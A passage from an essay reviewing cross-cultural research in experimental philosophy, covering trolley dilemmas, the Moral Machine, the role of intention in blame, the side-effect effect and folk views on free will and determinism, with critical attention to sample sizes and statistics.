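The evidence is weakest for the train, which is the case philosophers use. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.19. After allowing for age and gender, Gold and colleagues get 0.051, just short of significance, though they describe it as an effect of nationality. When they asked whether pulling the lever would be morally wrong, 45 per cent of the British and 36 per cent of the Chinese participants said yes. That difference is not significant and is in the opposite direction.

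This matters because the method of cases relies on verdicts about what is permissible, not on predictions of one's own behaviour. Someone can think it is all right to click the switch and still not want to do it themselves. But the two experiments don't fully separate judgement from action. In the first, Chinese participants also rated clicking the switch as less right than British participants did, and 31 per cent of them chose the neutral midpoint of the scale, compared with 4 per cent of the British.

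Gold and colleagues propose that the difference comes from fatalism, the belief, deeply rooted in Chinese tradition, that events should run their natural course. Their Chinese participants agreed more strongly with statements of this belief, and five of the 16 who would not pull the lever mentioned destiny, fate or nature. When the British and Chinese participants were analyzed together, people who believed more in fate were also less likely to say they would act. But because the Chinese group was both more fatalistic and less willing to act, some correlation would appear in the combined sample even if fatalism did not affect anyone's decision.

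### Villages in Mexico, Nicaragua and Papua

Nearly everyone in these studies was a student or an internet user. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser instead presented dilemmas about harm to rural Maya in Mexico, in their own language, Tseltal. In a 2010 paper, they reported that these villagers, like people in industrial societies, thought it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. But the villagers did not think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Stich and Machery list five experiments from this paper, each with only 30 or 31 people, so the finding that the villagers did not distinguish between acting and failing to act needs support from other studies.

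In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) surveyed an indigenous horticultural community in Nicaragua and found unusually high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more. The participants also did not treat acting as worse than failing to act.

A study in Papua, Indonesia, by contrast, found that the Yali, who live by small-scale farming in a remote valley, were less willing than Western participants to sacrifice one person for five. The researchers replaced the trolley with a falling tree because the Yali have no railways. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person*, 2021) that his team did not know why the Yali were less willing. The Yali may hold firmly to a rule against killing, but they also said they feared revenge by the victim's relatives, who might attack the person responsible,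 his family or the whole village.

If fear of revenge explains the answers, the Yali were judging a different case from the one philosophers intended. The story is meant to weigh one death against five, but the Yali were also counting deaths that would follow. Utilitarians who say that the surgeon should not operate also appeal to further deaths. A philosopher could add to the story that nobody will take revenge, but people who have seen feuds may be unable to set that possibility aside.

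The contrast between the Yali and the Nicaraguans is also a reason not to treat small-scale societies as a single type. Researchers who visited only one of these communities could easily have concluded that such societies reject sacrifice, or that they endorse it.

### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues used a website called the Moral Machine, which was mainly about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad, Joseph Henrich and others analysed the site's nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

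Each dilemma showed a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, and the visitor chose who should die. The victims varied in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because a computer combined these features largely at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that visitors would spare a character, averaged over the other features.

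The three strongest preferences were for saving people rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The researchers grouped countries with similar preferences into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin American countries and countries with some French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker among visitors in the Eastern cluster and much stronger among those in the Southern cluster, who also had a weaker preference for saving people over pets.

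These preferences differ mostly in strength. Visitors from the Eastern cluster still tended to save the young, but less often. An average can also hide how many people hold a view. If half of a country's visitors always saved the young and half chose at random, the average would look the same as if everyone moderately favoured the young.

Visitors chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated, as in the trolley study. The large number of visitors makes the estimates more precise but does not correct this bias.

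Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more basic objection in 2020. The Moral Machine had no option for treating people equally, so anyone who thought a car should ignore sex or social status still had to pick a victim. When Bigman and Gray added that option, people generally preferred that cars ignore these features. The original answers may still show which way people lean when they have to choose, but they are poor evidence that people think a doctor's life should count for more than a homeless person's. This is also a reason to be careful about using them as a standard for machines, including the language models that researchers have since tested on the same dilemmas.

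### Social class and age

In 2013, Stéphane Côté, Paul Piff and Robb Willer compared social classes within one country. Upper-class participants were more likely than lower-class ones to accept the sacrifice in the footbridge version, but not in the switch version. So the classes seem to differ in how much acceptance drops between the two versions, rather than in a general willingness to let one person die to save five.

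Côté and colleagues attribute this to differences in empathy. In their second study, where participants could take resources from one person to benefit several others, upper-class participants did so more often and reported less empathy for the person who lost out. In the third study, prompting participants to feel empathy reduced the association between class and these judgements. This is better evidence of a cause than most studies of group differences provide, because the researchers manipulated empathy instead of only measuring it. Still, three studies by one team are limited support for a general claim about class, particularly as Seyedsayamdost could not reproduce the class differences first reported for judgements about knowledge.

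Researchers have studied age more thoroughly. Ivar Hannikainen, Machery and Fiery Cushman asked in 2018 whether people are becoming more willing to accept sacrifices of this kind. In their first study, which had 4,134 participants according to Stich and Machery, older people were less accepting than younger ones. People might become less accepting as they age, or older generations might have been less accepting all their lives.

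To separate these explanations, the researchers went back to people who had judged the same dilemmas eight years earlier. Their answers had not changed overall, which counts against ageing as the explanation. Among people of the same age, those who answered in more recent years were more accepting of the sacrifice. Together, these results suggest a difference between generations. However, the trolley problem became much more famous over those years, and people who have met it before may answer differently.

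Awad and colleagues cite this trend to help explain why half of their participants favoured pushing the man off the footbridge. In Hannikainen's data, about 45 to 60 per cent of people born after 1990 accepted such sacrifices. If the trend is real, a philosopher who calls the wrongness of pushing obvious may be reporting the view of an older generation, and surveys from different decades can produce different results even if both are accurate.

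### Relational mobility and other explanations

Awad and colleagues propose that support for the sacrifice differs between countries because of relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Experiments in the West have found that people trust someone less if he endorses sacrificing one person for several. Losing trust is riskier where people cannot easily replace their friends, so they may avoid expressing this opinion, or come to find it unthinkable.

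The researchers had measurements of relational mobility for 23 of their countries. Acceptance of sacrifice was higher where mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch version, 0.56 for the loop version and 0.64 for the footbridge version (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none). Relational mobility can account statistically for about 45 per cent of the variation between these countries in the switch version. The association remained when the researchers allowed for national wealth, religiosity and individualism.

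Much of the correlation between relational mobility and acceptance of the sacrifice comes from Asia. Among Asian countries alone, the correlation for the switch version is 0.95, while the other countries cluster together with high mobility and high acceptance. The reported p-values and intervals imply that this analysis included only six Asian countries. With so few countries, the pattern could be due to another characteristic that happens to rise and fall with relational mobility, and neighbouring countries with a shared history are not independent data points.

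The researchers also concede that the theory could have led to the opposite prediction. Where people change partners freely, they have to compete to be chosen, so seeming untrustworthy could hurt them more. And nobody had shown that endorsing sacrifice damages a person's reputation in societies with low relational mobility, where the explanation implies the damage should be greatest.

A correlation between countries is also weak evidence about the individuals in them. Acceptance might be higher in mobile societies even if, within each society, the people who change friends most easily are no more accepting than others. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring acceptance and ease of changing friends in the same people, or by varying whether participants expect their friends to see their answers. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, acknowledged in a press release from the Max Planck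 Institute for Human Development that it was too early to claim a clear causal link.

The village studies cast doubt on a simple version of this explanation. It predicts that people in close communities, who depend on the same neighbours all their lives, will be cautious about endorsing sacrifice. That prediction holds for the Yali but not for the Nicaraguan community.

The evidence for collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, is no stronger. Bago and colleagues expected people in collectivist countries to be less accepting of sacrifice, reasoning that they feel more empathy for others, but found no evidence of this. They also expected force and killing as a means to affect judgments more in those countries, but their planned analyses were inconclusive. When they included the participants they had excluded, they found moderate evidence that these effects were linked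 to national collectivism in the speedboat story but not in the trolley one.

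## Intention, side effects and harmless wrongs across societies

Trolley dilemmas are about whether someone may choose to cause a death. When a harm has already happened, people usually want to know whether the person responsible meant it. Western law separates murder from manslaughter by intent, and psychologists had found that intent mattered in so many experiments that many of them took this to be universal. Nobody had tested it in small-scale societies outside the West until 2016.

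### Deliberate and accidental harm

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

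Each participant heard four stories, in which a man hits someone, takes someone's bag, poisons the village well or eats a forbidden food. In two of them he acts deliberately or has a motive. In the other two he acts by accident (he mistakes the bag for his own, for example) or has a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and what others would think of him. The three ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers combined them.

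Across all societies and stories, intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about 5. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the forbidden food, which fell just short of statistical significance. If 20 per cent of people condemned an accidental act, a factor of 20 would mean that 83 per cent condemned a deliberate one, and a factor of 1.5 would mean 27 per cent.

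Intention had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant effect overall among the Himba and on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Among the Hadza, it had little or no effect in the theft and poisoning stories, although people across the ten societies thought these acts did the most harm.

With about 32 people per society, only about 16 heard the deliberate version of any one story and 16 the accidental version, so failing to find an effect in one story and one society is weak evidence that there is none. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) describes further support for the Fijian result. In 2019, Rita McNamara and colleagues again found that indigenous Fijians gave more weight to outcomes than to intentions, though they thought a failed attempt to harm someone somewhat bad. They gave intentions more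 weight when the researchers first prompted them to think about thoughts. So Fijians can take intentions into account but ordinarily seem to give them less attention. This may reflect what anthropologists call opacity of mind, a set of beliefs and norms, common in the Pacific, that other people's thoughts are unknowable and that speculating about them is improper.

Barrett and colleagues also tested excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence greatly reduced condemnation almost everywhere, as did needing to get past the victim to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and the mistaken belief that two people were really fighting were both strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse on Yasawa. A man's sincere belief that hitting weak people is good for them did not reduce condemnation anywhere.

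These results count against what Barrett and colleagues call the strong moral intent hypothesis, that intentions matter in much the same way in all societies. The researchers think the results support a weak version, that a person's reasons for acting play some part in moral judgement everywhere. The evidence for this on Yasawa is thin. Only self-defence and the fire clearly worked as excuses there, and a bystander could see the attacker or the flames without knowing what anyone was thinking.

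### Strong families and strict liability

Curtin and colleagues propose that people give less weight to intentions in moral judgment where kinship is more intensive, meaning that family ties organise more of social life. In such societies people may marry cousins, live with relatives and hold land as a clan.

Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His clan is certain it was an accident, the victim's clan is certain it was murder, and everyone else is allied with one side or the other. If, by custom, the penalty depends only on the death, the clans can settle on one without agreeing on whether he meant to kill. Curtin and colleagues also suggest that people in a dense family network can predict how others will behave from their ties and obligations, so they gain less from working out others' motives. The data could be used to test whether kinship and the use of intentions go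 together, but not to test these explanations.

To see whether such customs exist outside surveys, the researchers searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, which holds people responsible for an outcome whether or not they intended it. They found enough information on only 38 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of them and absent in 12, and the evidence was mixed or unclear in the other 10. Among the Suku of Congo, any killing, planned or accidental, required a payment of two slaves. Among the Yi in China, clansmen decided that a man who had accidentally killed another man's son must die.

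These figures are a rough guide at best, because ethnographers may be more likely to record customs that surprise them, and three quarters of the examples of strict liability concern deaths. A rule that someone must pay also doesn't always mean that people blame them, since Western law makes people pay for some accidents too. Societies with more intensive kinship were slightly more likely to have strict liability, but the estimate was far from statistically significant.

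The survey data gave a clearer result. Curtin and colleagues returned to the ten societies that Barrett's team had studied and asked an ethnographer from each site to describe its kinship practices, without telling them why. Coders turned the answers into a kinship score. The table shows how much the gap between judgements of deliberate and accidental acts changes, in standard deviations, when the kinship score rises by one standard deviation.

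| Story | Change in the effect of intention | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | −0.53 | −0.68 to −0.38 |
| Physical harm | −0.30 | −0.45 to −0.15 |
| Poisoning | −0.22 | −0.35 to −0.09 |
| Forbidden food | −0.11 | −0.26 to 0.05 |

Intention mattered less where kinship was more intensive, significantly so in every story except the one about food. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis includes 321 people but only ten kinship scores, and its main model assumes that only kinship makes the effect of intention differ between societies. The two Western communities, where intention mattered most, also differ from the others in ways such as their courts and schools. The researchers registered their hypothesis only after some preliminary analysis.

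The Hadza seem to fit the theory poorly, because Curtin and colleagues associate mobile hunter-gatherers with wide, loose family networks, which should make intentions more important. Since the theory was based on differences already found in these ten societies, a convincing test would need other societies, preferably including non-Western ones with weak kinship.

### The chairman and the chief

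Barrett and colleagues mostly told participants whether an act was deliberate. Knobe has studied how people decide this for themselves. In his 2003 experiment, the chairman of a company approves a plan to increase profits. He knows that it will also harm the environment, and he doesn't care. Most participants (82 per cent) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

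This is the side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect. It is puzzling because one would expect people to decide what someone did intentionally before deciding whether to blame him. The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, so the badness of the result seems to influence the judgement about intention.

Young children show the effect too. In a 2006 study by Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen, a boy called Andy brings home a frog, knowing that it will make his friend Janine happy in one version of the story and upset in the other. Most three-year-olds could not follow the story and said that Andy cared how Janine would feel, even though they had been told that he did not. Four-year-olds understood, and were more likely to say that he had upset her intentionally than that he had made her happy intentionally. This does not settle whether the effect is innate, because four-year-olds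 have had plenty of time to learn from adults.

Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) made the widest cross-cultural comparison in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*. They changed the story to one about farming and the local environment, and replaced the chairman with a high chief in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica. The usual pattern was clear in the United States, South Korea and among Mexican coffee workers. It was weaker in Honduras, Costa Rica and among Guatemalan migrants in Mexico, but those groups had only 17 to 35 people each.

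In Samoa the pattern reversed, and more people said that the chief had intentionally helped than that he had intentionally harmed. All 73 participants judged both stories, but only 27 of them (about 37 per cent) showed the reversal individually, saying that the help was intentional and the harm was not. Another 10 said the opposite, and the remaining 36 gave the same answer to both stories.

The evidence for a reversal in Vanuatu is weaker. Robbins and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the people who changed their answers, but their percentages correspond to 18 of 28 people, which gives a p-value of about 0.19. People in both places praised the helpful chief significantly more than they blamed the harmful one. On an earlier trip, more than a hundred people had also leaned towards praise.

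Some of the participants in Samoa and Vanuatu also read about a commoner who made the same decision. When the side effect was good, 92 per cent of Samoans said the chief caused it intentionally, but only 42 per cent said so of the commoner. In Vanuatu the figures were 89 and 56 per cent. Status made no significant difference when the side effect was bad. The published percentages imply that roughly 80 per cent thought the commoner's harm was intentional, compared with about half for the commoner's help. Answers about the commoner therefore seem to lean the same way as in America.

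The word "chief" alone does not produce the reversal, since Americans who read about a high chief gave the usual answers. Status affects Americans' judgments differently. About half of those who read about an ordinary co-worker said the co-worker harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 11 of 12 who read about a chief executive.

Knobe thinks the reversal is about chiefs rather than what it means to act intentionally, and he attributes this view to Robbins and colleagues. They were more cautious, suggesting that the reversal might come from a different view of power but also that it probably reflected cultural differences in reasoning about intentional action.

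Robbins and colleagues point out that blaming a chief can have consequences that blaming a chief executive does not have. Kupfer et al. (2026) similarly argue in *Mental states* that people in general require better evidence of someone's state of mind before blaming him than before praising him, because blame can provoke retaliation and praise carries little risk. This fits the Samoan answers quite well. It fits the American ones less well, because Americans readily blame the chairman for a harmful side effect he was indifferent to but will not praise him for a helpful one.

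Evidence from India is mixed. According to Robbins and colleagues, Knobe and Arudra Burra found the usual pattern in 2006 with a Hindi version of the story, but their 61 participants were students at Princeton and Yale. Cory Clark and colleagues reported in 2017 that Indian participants, tested in Hindi or English, judged helpful acts more intentional than harmful ones. As with the Buick story, students at American universities may not be representative of people elsewhere.

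A related effect occurs in judgements about knowledge. In one story, a mayor signs a contract that he believes will harm people, unaware that someone has swapped it for another that happens to harm them too. Americans are more willing to say that he knew he would harm people than to say, in a matching story about helping, that he knew he would help them. Yuan and Kim found the same effect in China and South Korea. They also tested versions about what an onlooker knows. Chinese participants showed the effect in most of these stories but not in the one about the mayor, even when the researchers repeated the test. Knobe suggests that this has to do with how people in China think about mayors, which would make it similar to the case of the chiefs.

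### Flags and family dogs

Other moral differences concern acts that researchers describe as harmless. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) gave 360 Brazilian and American adults and children stories about such acts. In one, someone cleans a toilet with a flag. In another, a family eats its own dog after a car kills it.

Students at elite universities treated these acts as breaches of social convention, like calling a teacher by her first name, or as matters of personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought the acts were morally wrong. Haidt writes, however, that judgments varied much more between social classes within each country than between Brazil and the United States.

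The study divided its participants by country, class and age into eight groups, with an average of at most 45 people in each. Class is also hard to separate from education, because the participants who stood out were students at elite universities. They may have learned at university to ask whether an act harms anyone before condemning it.

Psychologists disagree about whether people who condemn these acts regard them as harmless. Someone might think that misusing a flag hurts those who fought for it, or that a family who ate their dog could fall ill. Kurt Gray argues that people who condemn an apparently harmless act usually see a victim in it. If he is right, the classes might share a rule against causing harm but disagree about what counts as harm.

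Haidt and colleagues have some evidence against this. Among the people who moralised, feelings about an act predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was, which suggests that disgust or disrespect mattered to them apart from any harm. However, a few questions about harm may not capture everything people have in mind, and a vague sense that someone will suffer could show up in their feelings instead.

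The forbidden food story in Barrett's study is a similar case. The effect of intention varied less between societies in this story than in the other three. This might mean that people everywhere care less about intentions when someone breaks a taboo. But participants also thought this act did the least harm, and people who see little wrong with it would be lenient whether or not the man meant to do it.

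### Different rules or different cases

A philosopher who wants to use the side-effect story as evidence might avoid the Samoan reversal by making the decision-maker in the story someone of lower status.

Differences in how people judge accidents are harder to remove by rewriting the story. When a story makes it clear that a man took the wrong bag by mistake, people who condemn him as harshly as a thief seem to be applying a different moral rule. Ethnographers have recorded openly stated rules of the same kind, which makes it less likely that the participants misunderstood. This disagreement is larger than most of the replicated findings about knowledge or gender, and it goes deeper than the differences in trolley judgements between countries. In all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, people accepted the switch more often than the push, but on Yasawa the contrast between deliberate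 and accidental harm largely disappeared. Anyone who used that contrast to argue that blame depends on intention would be relying on a judgement that is strong in Los Angeles but weak or absent in parts of Fiji.

Disagreement about harmless wrongs concerns whether an act is a moral matter at all, and it occurs within countries as well as between them. Students at an elite university would probably call the act in the flag story a question of manners or taste, while many poorer people in the same country would call it wrong.

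## Free will and moral responsibility across cultures

In Los Angeles, if not everywhere, someone who takes the wrong bag by mistake has an excuse. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every decision. If it is true, a thief's decision to steal followed from events before his birth, and everyone might have an excuse for everything they do. Incompatibilists conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe could be free or fully responsible. Compatibilists disagree, often on the grounds that the thief still did what he wanted and knew what he was doing.

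Compatibilists and incompatibilists have both claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Daniel Dennett claimed in 1984 that when people hold someone responsible, they do not care at all whether that person could have done otherwise. Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that, in his experience, most people start out as natural incompatibilists.

### Universe A and the man who kills his family

Early survey results supported Dennett's view. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that deduces from the laws of nature that a man named Jeremy will rob a bank, twenty years before he is born. Jeremy robs the bank, and 83 per cent of participants said he was morally blameworthy.

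Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that emotion had influenced these answers. They had University of Utah students read about two universes. In Universe A, which is deterministic, John's decision to have French fries has to happen, given the past. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

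Of the students who answered the abstract question, 86 per cent said that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible, but 72 per cent of those who read the concrete case of Bill said that he was fully responsible.

The story about Bill was longer than the abstract question, so students might have forgotten that his actions were determined. In a one-sentence version, 50 per cent said that Bill could be fully responsible, still far more than for the abstract question. The published test statistic for this comparison matches 10 of 20 students saying that Bill could be fully responsible and 18 of 21 denying responsibility in the abstract. The well-known figure of 86 per cent denying responsibility therefore seems to come from about 21 people, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 65 to 95 per cent.

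To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe compared two particular men, a rapist and a tax cheat. Most participants said the tax cheat could not be fully responsible in Universe A, but a clear majority said the rapist could. In Universe B, most said either man could be fully responsible. This suggests that strong emotion pushes people towards compatibilist answers, although only 44 people judged the men in Universe A.

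Nichols and Knobe lean towards the view that emotion stops people from applying their incompatibilist theory correctly. But emotion may also be part of how people normally judge responsibility. If so, people's abstract answers could be less revealing than their verdicts on Bill. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out the contradiction to 19 people and asked them to choose, ten kept the general principle and nine kept the verdict on Bill.

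### The abstract question in four places

All of these students were American. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) put the abstract question to 231 university students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Knobe, who worked on the study, had expected incompatibilism to be a Western tendency.

| Students | Number | Our universe is not deterministic | Full responsibility is impossible in Universe A |
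|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% |

Most students in all four places gave the incompatibilist answer. The differences between places were not significant, but the samples were too small to rule out large gaps. For Hong Kong and the United States, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in one direction to 30 in the other. The Indian and Hong Kong students also attended English-speaking universities and took the survey in English. Sarkissian and colleagues acknowledge that people with less exposure to Western ideas might answer differently.

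Among the minority who thought our universe was deterministic, 61 per cent said that people in such a universe can be fully responsible. Perhaps people keep believing in moral responsibility whatever they believe about physics. An experiment by Cory Clark and colleagues in *Forget the Folk* (2019) supports this. Participants who had read an argument for determinism were more likely to call determinism compatible with free will than incompatible, while those who had read an argument for indeterminism were more likely to call it incompatible.

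### Bill and Martin in twenty countries

*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger survey, of 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each participant read one of two murder stories, assigned at random. One is another version of the story about Bill in a deterministic universe.

The other is a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 challenged the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. Suppose a man stays home on Sunday because he wants to rest, unaware that his front door has jammed and he could not have left. He still seems to have stayed freely. In the survey's version, scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain, which they will use to make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to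 kill Adam, so the scientists never intervene.

Martin could not have avoided the murder, but his decision came from him. Bill's decision can be traced back to the beginning of the universe, so he lacks what philosophers call ultimate sourcehood. The contrast isn't perfect, because Martin could at least have begun to decide against the murder, which would have made the scientists step in.

Participants said whether the killer acted freely, then used scales from 1 to 7 to rate his control, his blameworthiness and the punishment he deserved. These results include only participants who passed a comprehension check.

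| Judgement | Bill | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Control | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Blame | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Punishment | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The answers about Martin support Frankfurt's view. The answers about Bill are harder to classify because they looked slightly incompatibilist about freedom but compatibilist about responsibility. Most people denied that Bill acted freely, and on average they thought he had little control, but they still tended to blame him and favour punishment.

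In a reanalysis, Knobe classed the 47 per cent who said that Bill acted freely as compatibilists and found no significant difference between world regions. Knobe describes the question as whether an agent in a deterministic universe can have free will, but participants were judging a particular murderer. The result is therefore not a replication of the earlier agreement on the abstract question about responsibility.

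The regional averages are close. The published regression figures imply that Asia and Europe differ by no more than about 6 or 7 points. But Hannikainen and colleagues also compared individual sites and found significant differences, even on whether Bill acted freely, so countries within a region can disagree even when regional averages are similar.

The regions also differed on blame. The next table shows how much more or less participants in Asia blamed each killer than participants elsewhere did, in points on the seven-point scale.

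| Asia compared with | Blame for Bill | Blame for Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.81 more | 0.31 less |
| Middle East | 1.00 more | 0.72 less |
| North and South America | 0.34 more (not significant) | 0.90 less |

Asian participants were also less likely than the others to say that Martin acted freely. The odds of that answer were nearly four times as high in Europe as in Asia, and about eight times as high in the Americas. Together with the overall figure of 82 per cent, these odds imply that roughly two thirds of the Asian participants still thought he acted freely. The regional difference is large, but the majority in each region probably gave the same answer.

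As a result, participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia blamed the two men about equally, whereas people in most places outside Asia clearly blamed Martin more.

Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that Asian participants paid less attention to sourcehood because they tend to explain behaviour by a person's situation rather than character. People who think this way might see both killers as driven by outside pressures, which should make them lenient towards both, but Asian participants blamed Bill more than Europeans did. The survey didn't measure how people explain behaviour, and the researchers accept that another cultural difference could be responsible. The two stories also differ in motive and number of victims, since Bill kills four people so that he can be with his secretary, while Martin kills one man who is having an affair with his wife.

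Research with children provides some support for a cultural difference. Chernyak, Kushnir and colleagues reported in 2013 that between the ages of four and eleven, American children came to believe more strongly that people can choose to break social norms, for instance by making a classmate cry. Nepali children showed no such change. This support is indirect, because a child can think that norms limit what people can do without having any view about determinism.

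Differences between languages also complicate these comparisons. *The weirdness of belief in free will* compares the English term "free will" with its equivalents in four languages, and reports that the Lithuanian expression refers to the same concept but the Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian ones do not. Hannikainen and colleagues asked whether the killer acted freely, which may be easier to translate, but speakers of the 16 languages could still have been answering slightly different questions, even where the percentages were similar.

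### What participants take determinism to mean

Critics of these studies doubt that participants understood determinism. Dylan Murray and Nahmias argue that many people who deny responsibility in Universe A make a mistake called bypassing, which is thinking that what people there want and believe has no effect on what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this, since John's desire for French fries can be one of the causes of his decision to have them. A compatibilist could agree that people whose wishes made no difference would not be responsible.

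Other participants may confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that John will have French fries no matter what. If *P*₀ is the past, *L* the laws of nature and *P* the present, determinism is the claim that □((*P*₀ ∧ *L*) → *P*), meaning that this past and these laws could not have led to any other present. Fatalism is the claim that □*P*, meaning that the present could not have been different. In a deterministic universe, John might have had soup if the past had been different.

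Compatibilist answers are open to a different doubt because people may add indeterminism to the story, an error known as intrusion. Someone who says that Bill acted freely may imagine that he could have changed his mind at the last moment even if everything before then had been the same. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) re-examined two classic studies and concluded that such assumptions undermine the evidence that people are naturally compatibilist.

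Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, tested for all three mistakes using the stories about Universe A and the supercomputer. They classified 475 of 585 participants (81 per cent) as misunderstanding determinism. Yet in the Universe A study, only about 6 per cent failed a simpler check, which asked whether everything there is completely caused by what happened before. Participants could pass this check by recognising a sentence from the story, without working out what follows from it.

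The 81 per cent figure may be too high, because people who understand determinism could accept some of the test statements. One statement, meant to detect bypassing, is that it is not up to John whether he eats fries. Incompatibilists believe roughly this. Another, meant to detect intrusion, is that John could have decided against the fries although his decision was completely caused. Many compatibilists would agree, meaning that he would have decided differently if he had wanted to. Nadelhoffer and colleagues say they worded the bypassing statements to avoid this kind of objection, but I doubt a reader could tell every confused answer from a considered one.

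Five studies reported in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) found that people generally distinguish determinism from fate. But many participants also thought that a person could be free and responsible even if fate guaranteed what he did. These participants would count as compatibilists in most surveys, though they may just attribute free will whatever the scenario.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, interprets the bypassing answers differently. He accepts that they are probably false, but thinks they reflect a real belief that determinism would destroy ordinary human agency. People say that a computer's output in a deterministic universe would still depend on its data and code, but deny that a person's actions would depend on her beliefs and values. They also think someone in such a universe could give in to a craving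 for ice cream but could not resist it. If participants had simply misread the word "caused", they should have made the same mistake about the computer.

In the comments on that post, Samuel Murray replied that a fair number of participants contradict themselves. They agree both that a person will act in a certain way no matter what and that there is a slight chance he will choose otherwise. Murray thinks people who have not studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they feel two conflicting pulls, as philosophers do, but are less bothered by them.

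### How much of the agreement could be a shared mistake

If the 81 per cent misunderstanding rate applied to the four-country study, only about 44 of its 231 students would have understood the question, or roughly 8 to 13 in each place. That would be far too few to show that people who understand determinism agree about it across cultures. This is a pessimistic estimate, because the rate comes from different participants and a disputed test, but the study had no check that could rule it out.

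A check in the twenty-country survey excluded 31 per cent of those who read about Bill, because they denied that earlier events had brought about the murder and that it had to happen. Removing them should have reduced intrusion, but fatalists would still pass the check, as would people who thought Bill's desires made no difference. The answers that Bill did not act freely are therefore more open to doubt than the answers that he did.

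Guessing alone can't explain the even split on the yes-or-no question, because participants who said that Bill acted freely also tended to attribute more control (a correlation of 0.51) and more blame (0.46) to him. However, a consistent misreading could produce the same pattern.

If people everywhere misread determinism in the same ways, their shared answers may show something about how people think about choice, but they would be weak evidence of a shared view about free will and determinism. Differences in how often people misread it could also hide a real disagreement between countries. To find out, researchers would need to give the more demanding tests in several countries and compare the answers of those who pass.

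Martin's story avoids much of this problem because readers can follow it without understanding determinism. Only about one in eight participants failed its comprehension check, which asked whether the scientists had to interfere. Confusion is therefore less likely to explain the cultural difference in judgments about Martin's freedom.

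## Personality, reflectiveness and judgements about free will

Judgements about whether Bill acted freely varied far more within each region than between regions. Personality may explain some of the variation within regions.

In a 2009 study, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely gave 58 people a story in which psychologists are convinced that our thoughts, desires and plans completely cause our decisions, and that events before our birth ultimately cause those thoughts. In the story, John kills his wife to marry his lover. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the decision was "up to him", that he made it of his own free will and that he was morally responsible. The averages were 5.3, 5.1 and 5.7, on the compatibilist side of the scale.

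Participants also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire with two items on extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, energetic and emotionally expressive. The more extraverted they were, the more strongly they agreed that John was free and responsible. The most extraverted quarter scored 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations higher than the least extraverted quarter, who were roughly neutral about whether he was free. Each quarter had only about 15 people, and comparing the two extremes makes a link look stronger than it is across the whole group. No other personality trait predicted the answers, and neither did gender or a measure of impulsive thinking.

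Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will* reports that the participants were undergraduates. Its title is slightly misleading, because participants judged whether John would be free if determinism were true. Someone can believe in free will because she thinks determinism is false, as most people seem to.

### Combining twenty-five studies

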